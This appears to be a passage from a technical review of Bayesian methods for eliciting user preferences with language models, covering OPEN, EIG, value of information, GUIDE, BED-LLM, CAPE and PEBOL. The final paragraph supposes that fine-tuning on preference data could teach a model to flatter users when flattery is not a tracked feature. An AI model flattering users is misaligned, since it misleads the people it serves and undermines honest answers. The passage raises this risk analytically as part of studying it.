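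The film task of Li, Chang and Garcia offers a more direct comparison with OPEN. A system scores 100 if it always recommends the film the user would like best, and about 50 if it picks at random. The highest published score for a language model was 84.3, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A particle filter that chose questions by EIG, the same combination as in OPEN, scored 96.5. This gap probably overstates the Bayesian method's advantage with real people, because the simulated users follow its model of preferences exactly and the film attributes are known in advance.

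### Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian one

Language models can also learn from the Bayesian calculation. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to copy the Bayesian Assistant's flight recommendations, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained the same models on the flights users actually preferred. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
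|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant is often wrong, but it works better as a teacher than one that is always right. In the early rounds, the correct answer depends on tastes that the user has not yet revealed, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guesses are what a good recommender would conclude from the evidence so far.

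The skill also carried over to shopping for real products, where a Bayesian model is hard to write down. Gemma, trained only on flights, improved its shopping accuracy from 54% to 73%. With human users, the trained models beat the Bayesian Assistant. That result counts less against OPEN, because the Bayesian Assistant checks only whether a set of preferences is compatible with each choice, while OPEN's Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices.

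In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. They also used simple classifiers to read estimates of the user's tastes from each model's internal activity. The model trained on correct answers had less accurate estimates and didn't make full use of them in its recommendations.

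Li, Chang and Garcia found a similar weakness in a model that asks its own questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which a Bayesian program questioned simulated film viewers. A version trained only on the program's questions and final recommendations picked the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time. A version also trained on the program's running estimate of the weights did so 34.5% of the time, close to the program's own 41%. The first version asked reasonably good questions, and an ideal calculation applied to the answers recovered much of the program's success. The model mainly lacked the ability to work out the weights and compare the films, which OPEN leaves to its Bayesian model.

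The same experiment shows how much EIG helps. A model found the favourite film only 17.6% of the time when it learned from a program that asked random questions, with the running estimates still included.

Other researchers reward a model for informative questions instead of giving it examples to copy. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, used EIG as part of the reward in 20 Questions. This more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but added only 2 to 4 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The trained models ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM, which makes many calls to a language model to estimate EIG at every turn. OPEN has less to gain from such training because computing its EIG already takes little computation.

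It is unclear how far a learned questioning strategy carries over to new tasks. When Li, Chang and Garcia trained a model on two of their three tasks, it did no better than an untrained model on the third. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, had more success by rewarding a small reasoning model for questions with high EIG. After training on 20 Questions with diseases as the hidden objects, the model gathered better information from simulated patients. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points. Before this training, the same model did worse at 20 Questions when it was allowed to reason.

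The reward depends on which possibilities the researchers include when they calculate EIG. In one experiment, Kriz and colleagues included only mammals, so "Is it a mammal?" earned no reward. When the game later covered all animals, the model did worse on non-mammals than it had before training.

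## What OPEN assumes about a person's values, and how later systems relax it

OPEN is a method of value learning, which means inferring what people want from their answers or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. Roboticists used almost the same model years earlier. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studied how a self-driving car could learn the driving style a person prefers. People find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or rate one on a ten-point scale, but they can say which of two they prefer. So the program showed people pairs of trajectories and used their choices to infer a reward function, a rule for scoring any trajectory. As in OPEN, the score is a weighted sum of features, such as speed. Handa and colleagues cite the paper as a precedent for OPEN.

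The two methods choose questions differently. Sadigh and colleagues picked the comparison that would remove the most "volume" from the set of weights still considered possible. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, notes that later researchers found cases where volume removal fails. For example, if a program shows the same trajectory twice, the person picks each copy with 50% probability, so either answer counts as removing half the volume. No question can guarantee removing more than half, so this one scores as well as any other, even though the answer reveals nothing.

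EIG avoids this because its second term cancels the uncertainty that comes from indifference. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), questions chosen by information gain revealed simulated users' preferences faster than those chosen by volume removal, and led to fewer wrong answers early on. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) adopted information gain because it gave consistently better results.

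OPEN adds GPT-4 as the source of the features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, observe that engineers usually write features by hand, and that a poor set gives an inaccurate model of the person. They kept the handwritten features and trained a neural network on the person's comparisons to supply an extra one. This improved predictions in a driving task, but interpreting what the network had learned took further analysis, whereas GPT-4's features come with names in plain English.

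### Asking only when the answer matters

Assistance games frame the same problem more broadly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, although neither is an explicit goal of the game.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that in such a game, what the robot should infer from an action depends on how the human would have acted with other goals. OPEN settles this in advance by assuming everyone answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A reader who wants to signal a dislike of politics might reject every option that contains it, even when it comes with a favorite topic, and OPEN would then overestimate the dislike.

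A robot in an assistance game also has something to do besides asking questions. Information is useful to it only if it leads to a better action. The usual measure is the value of information:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid y, q]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

where $U(a,\theta)$ is how good action $a$ is for a person with preferences θ. The first term is the expected result of acting after the answer, and the second is the expected result of acting now.

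EIG can rank questions differently. Suppose a program must recommend either a science article or a sports article, and there is an 80% chance that the reader prefers science. There is also a 50% chance that the reader prefers cooking to travel. Assume the reader always answers accurately and a correct recommendation is worth 1.

| Question | EIG | Correct recommendation after the answer | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
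| Science or sports? | 0.72 bits | 100% | 0.2 |
| Cooking or travel? | 1 bit | 80% | 0 |

OPEN would ask about cooking and travel because it maximises information about all the weights, whether or not they affect a decision. This did little harm in its user study, where the 15 test pairs covered many subjects and most weights could affect at least one pair. It would matter more for an assistant with one task to complete. OPEN also has no rule for when to stop asking, so the study used a five-minute limit to end the questions.

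*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant built on this principle. A language model proposes several interpretations of a request and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

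On ambiguous factual questions, two alternatives that aimed to reduce uncertainty, one by maximising EIG, gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's. With GPT-5.4-mini, they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

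*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) directly extends OPEN to recommend investment portfolios. Each particle, or guess at the user's weights, implies a ranking of the available portfolios, and GUIDE picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about that ranking. Uncertainty about weights that cannot change the ranking therefore no longer affects which question it picks. But a question that only settles which of two bad portfolios is worse still scores well, although the answer would not change the recommendation.

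### A fixed list of features

OPEN can explain a choice only with the ten features on its list. If something else drives the choice, OPEN attributes that effect, positive or negative, to a listed feature.

Suppose a reader likes health articles, with a weight of 1, but dislikes alarming articles, with a weight of −2. "Alarming" is not on the list. A calm health article is worth 1 to this reader and an alarming one −1. OPEN repeatedly compares health articles with calm travel articles, which are worth 0, and 80% of the health articles that GPT-4 invents are about outbreaks and other dangers. The reader then chooses health with probability

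$$0.8 \times \sigma(-1) + 0.2 \times \sigma(1) = 0.8 \times 0.27 + 0.2 \times 0.73 \approx 0.36$$

If the weight on travel is known to be 0, the health weight that best fits these answers is about −0.57, so OPEN would infer that the reader dislikes health articles when they actually like them.

As long as four in five health articles are alarming, the average prediction is right and the error doesn't show. It shows when an article has only one of the two traits. OPEN would predict that the reader picks a calm article on the benefits of walking over a travel article 36% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. It would predict that the reader picks a travel article about a plane crash over a calm travel article 50% of the time, when the true figure is 12%.

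More questions of this kind would narrow OPEN's probability distribution around the wrong weight. EIG does not reveal the error, because it is calculated from the same incomplete model.

Handa and colleagues suggest that future work could add features during the conversation. GUIDE does this by having a language model propose new dimensions, such as sustainability. GUIDE accepts a proposed dimension only if it corresponds to measured properties of the portfolios and covers something the existing dimensions miss.

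Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio is for the investor than the best of the 75 available. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five questions, GUIDE's was 0.038, more than 90% below OPEN's.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of the added features. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OPEN on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. GUIDE also started with data from a national survey of investors and could use each investor's opening message, which OPEN's method cannot interpret. A comparison between versions of GUIDE is more informative. The table shows the share of the initial regret that each system removed per turn, up to its best turn. Both versions of GUIDE had the survey data and could refine the weights only through pairwise comparisons.

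| Simulated investor | OPEN | GUIDE, fixed dimensions | GUIDE, can add dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, young | 0.036 | 0.198 | 0.237 |
| Balanced, mid-career | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.245 |
| Conservative, retired | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Concerned with sustainability | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.244 |
| Concerned with global spread | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.281 |

Adding dimensions helped most with the last two investors, whose concerns are less standard. With fixed dimensions, GUIDE made slower progress than OPEN with these investors, perhaps because OPEN's list, written by a language model, happened to cover more of what they cared about. The investors' hidden preferences were weighted sums of portfolio features, which suits both systems.

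BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, does without a feature list. Its hypotheses about the person are pieces of text. For film preferences, each is a paragraph describing someone's taste, so it could say that a viewer likes science fiction unless it is bleak. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model writes a varied batch of hypotheses, given the conversation so far.
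2. The model estimates how likely each hypothesis makes the answers already received. The program discards any hypothesis that makes one of them too unlikely, and treats the rest as equally probable.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, the model gives the probability of every answer under every hypothesis. The program calculates EIG from these probabilities and asks the best question.

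In the film test, the program could ask each of 200 simulated users five questions. After each answer it recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a prompted model. The advantage was clearest when different kinds of model played the questioner and the user, which is closer to questioning a real person.

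The filtering in step 2 turns out to be essential. Choudhury and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time in 20 Questions. These are GPT-4o's success rates at guessing animals, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full BED-LLM | 93% |
| GPT-4o picks from the proposed questions, without calculating EIG | 70% |
| Prompting alone | 45% |
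| EIG calculated from unfiltered hypotheses | 25% |

Without the filter, GPT-4o often proposed animals that contradicted earlier answers, and it became too confident too soon. Calculating EIG over those hypotheses worked worse than not calculating it, which shows that a good rule for choosing questions can't make up for bad beliefs about the person. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models may contradict earlier answers less often.

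Describing values in text also has disadvantages compared with using weights. BED-LLM treats a hypothesis that barely passes the filter the same as one that fits every answer well, whereas OPEN's probabilities distinguish them. If the threshold is strict, one careless answer can eliminate an accurate description. BED-LLM can still consider only the descriptions the language model generates.

### Tastes that go together

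OPEN's prior draws each weight independently, so learning that someone loves science doesn't change the estimate of how much they like technology. Real readers who like one probably tend to like the other. Suppose both weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population, with a correlation of 0.6. Learning that a reader's weight on science is 2 would then raise the expected weight on technology to 1.2 and reduce its variance from 1 to 0.64, without asking about technology.

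*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns such correlations from other users' complete profiles. CAPE personalises answers to medical, mathematical and other reasoning problems, where users differ in preferences such as tone and detail. In one example, CAPE next asks about humor if the user wants a conversational tone and about formal definitions if the user rejects it.

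CAPE asked five questions, chosen from 15 criteria. A user typically cared about two to four of those criteria. On the scoring scale, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE scored 77–87 across four kinds of problem, while a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 72–82.

Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what people in general want, and the interview added only 4 to 6 points. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, the score stayed close to that of the average profile no matter how many questions the system asked. Choosing questions adaptively mattered less, since five questions chosen this way did as well as six random ones.

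The users were simulated with the protocols of the PrefDisco benchmark. CAPE still depends on a fixed list of criteria. Correlations help with typical people but can mislead about unusual ones, such as a scientist who finds gadgets tedious, a risk that independent weights avoid. Bose and colleagues warn that the population data may contain social biases, and that inferred preferences may differ from what a user needs. They recommend telling users when a system is acting on an inference and letting them correct it.

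OPEN could use such correlations if it kept a full covariance matrix, but it has no data from other readers to estimate them.

OPEN also can't represent an absolute rule such as "never show me recipes with meat", because it adds up the weights of an option's features, and enough good features can always outweigh a bad one. GUIDE stores such rules separately and removes any option that breaks one.

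### Answers limited to A or B

A reader who likes both of OPEN's options, or neither, still has to pick one, so their choices can't show how much they like the topics overall. Every option contains exactly two topics, so adding the same number to all ten weights changes the value of both options equally and leaves the choice probabilities the same.

Suppose one reader has a weight of 1.5 on science and 1 on every other topic, while another has −1.5 on science and −2 on every other topic. The first enjoys every topic and the second dislikes them all, but both are equally likely to give any particular answer to any question that OPEN can ask.

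Real articles cover different numbers of topics, and the two readers choose differently when they do. Given one article about science alone and another about food and travel, the first reader would choose science 38% of the time and the second 92%. The answers OPEN collects don't distinguish the two readers, so its predictions have to rely on the prior, which is centred on zero. A few questions that compare one topic with two, or a "neither" button, would help distinguish them.

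Another way around the problem is to let people answer in words. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method for this, PEBOL, in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*. For each item, such as a film, PEBOL keeps a Beta distribution over how much the user likes the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of using feature weights. The distribution's parameters, α and β, both start at 1, and its mean is α/(α + β).

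PEBOL picks an item that the user may like or whose rating is still uncertain, and a language model writes a question about some aspect of it, such as whether the user wants a children's film. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another (natural language inference), then estimates the probability $w$ that each item's description implies the stated preference. PEBOL adds $w$ to the item's α and $1 - w$ to its β. Suppose the user says yes, and *The Lion King* and *Titanic* both have an expected rating of 0.5. A $w$ of 0.9 raises the rating of *The Lion King* to 0.63, and a $w$ of 0.1 lowers that of *Titanic* to 0.37.

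Austin and colleagues simulated users who each liked one item out of 100. A method scored 1 if it ranked that item first, 1/2 if second, and so on, with 0 for anything outside the top ten. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, against 0.17 for Gemini Pro and 0.12 for GPT-3.5, both prompted to run the interview themselves. Its lead over Gemini Pro was small for films (0.18 against 0.15) and negligible for recipes (0.17 against 0.16). Those models are several generations old. The simulated users could only answer yes or no, so the test did not measure how well PEBOL handles free text.

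GUIDE accepts free text. A language model rates how strongly a statement such as "I love volatility" bears on each dimension, and in which direction. GUIDE turns these ratings into a limited update of the same particles it uses for comparisons. Handa and colleagues suggested a similar approach, combining open-ended questions with OPEN's predictions.

The benefit of mixing question types is less clear. After one question, the full system's regret (0.278) was almost identical to that of a version restricted to comparisons (0.279). The full system did at least as well as the restricted version up to the fifth turn. After that, its recommendations to two of the five investors fluctuated, while the restricted version kept improving and ended with lower regret. PEBOL's regret after one question was 0.651, about the same as OPEN's.

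### Choices and values

All these systems assume that people have preferences and reveal them in their answers. But what people choose can differ from what they endorse on reflection. Someone may click on celebrity gossip every evening and wish they didn't. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes, which cancel out over many answers, but not for a consistent habit like this one, so a system that learned from this person's clicks would give gossip a high weight.

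OPEN asks readers which articles they would prefer and doesn't track their clicks, so they can answer according to what they think they should read. It is unknown whether people do this. The user study compared OPEN's predictions with participants' answers to more questions of the same kind, but didn't test whether they would read the articles they picked or be glad to have read them. A designer could instead ask which article readers would want a recommender to show more often. The calculations would be the same, but the weights would be closer to describing the values readers endorse.

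Handa and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that a system aligned with a user's preferences may also align with "unwanted or dangerous tendencies", and call for guidelines on the values that models should follow. They also warn that someone could use preference data to manipulate people. This risk applies to OPEN because it is designed to build a precise record of a person's preferences in a few minutes.

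OPEN argues for explicit weights because people can inspect them. A reader who sees a high weight on gossip could ask the program to lower it, which is harder when the preference is only implicit in a language model's reading of a transcript. But a readable weight can still be wrong. In the missing-feature example, the reader would see a negative weight on health but no sign that alarming articles caused it.

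Handa and colleagues tested OPEN only on news articles, but they also propose using it to study how to gather preference data for fine-tuning language models. In that setting, the options would be whole replies, and the features would be qualities such as accuracy, tone and caution. Missing features would also be more dangerous. If people prefer flattering replies but flattery is not one of the features, OPEN might attribute the preference to a friendly tone or even to accuracy, and the fine-tuned model would repeat the mistake in conversations with other people.
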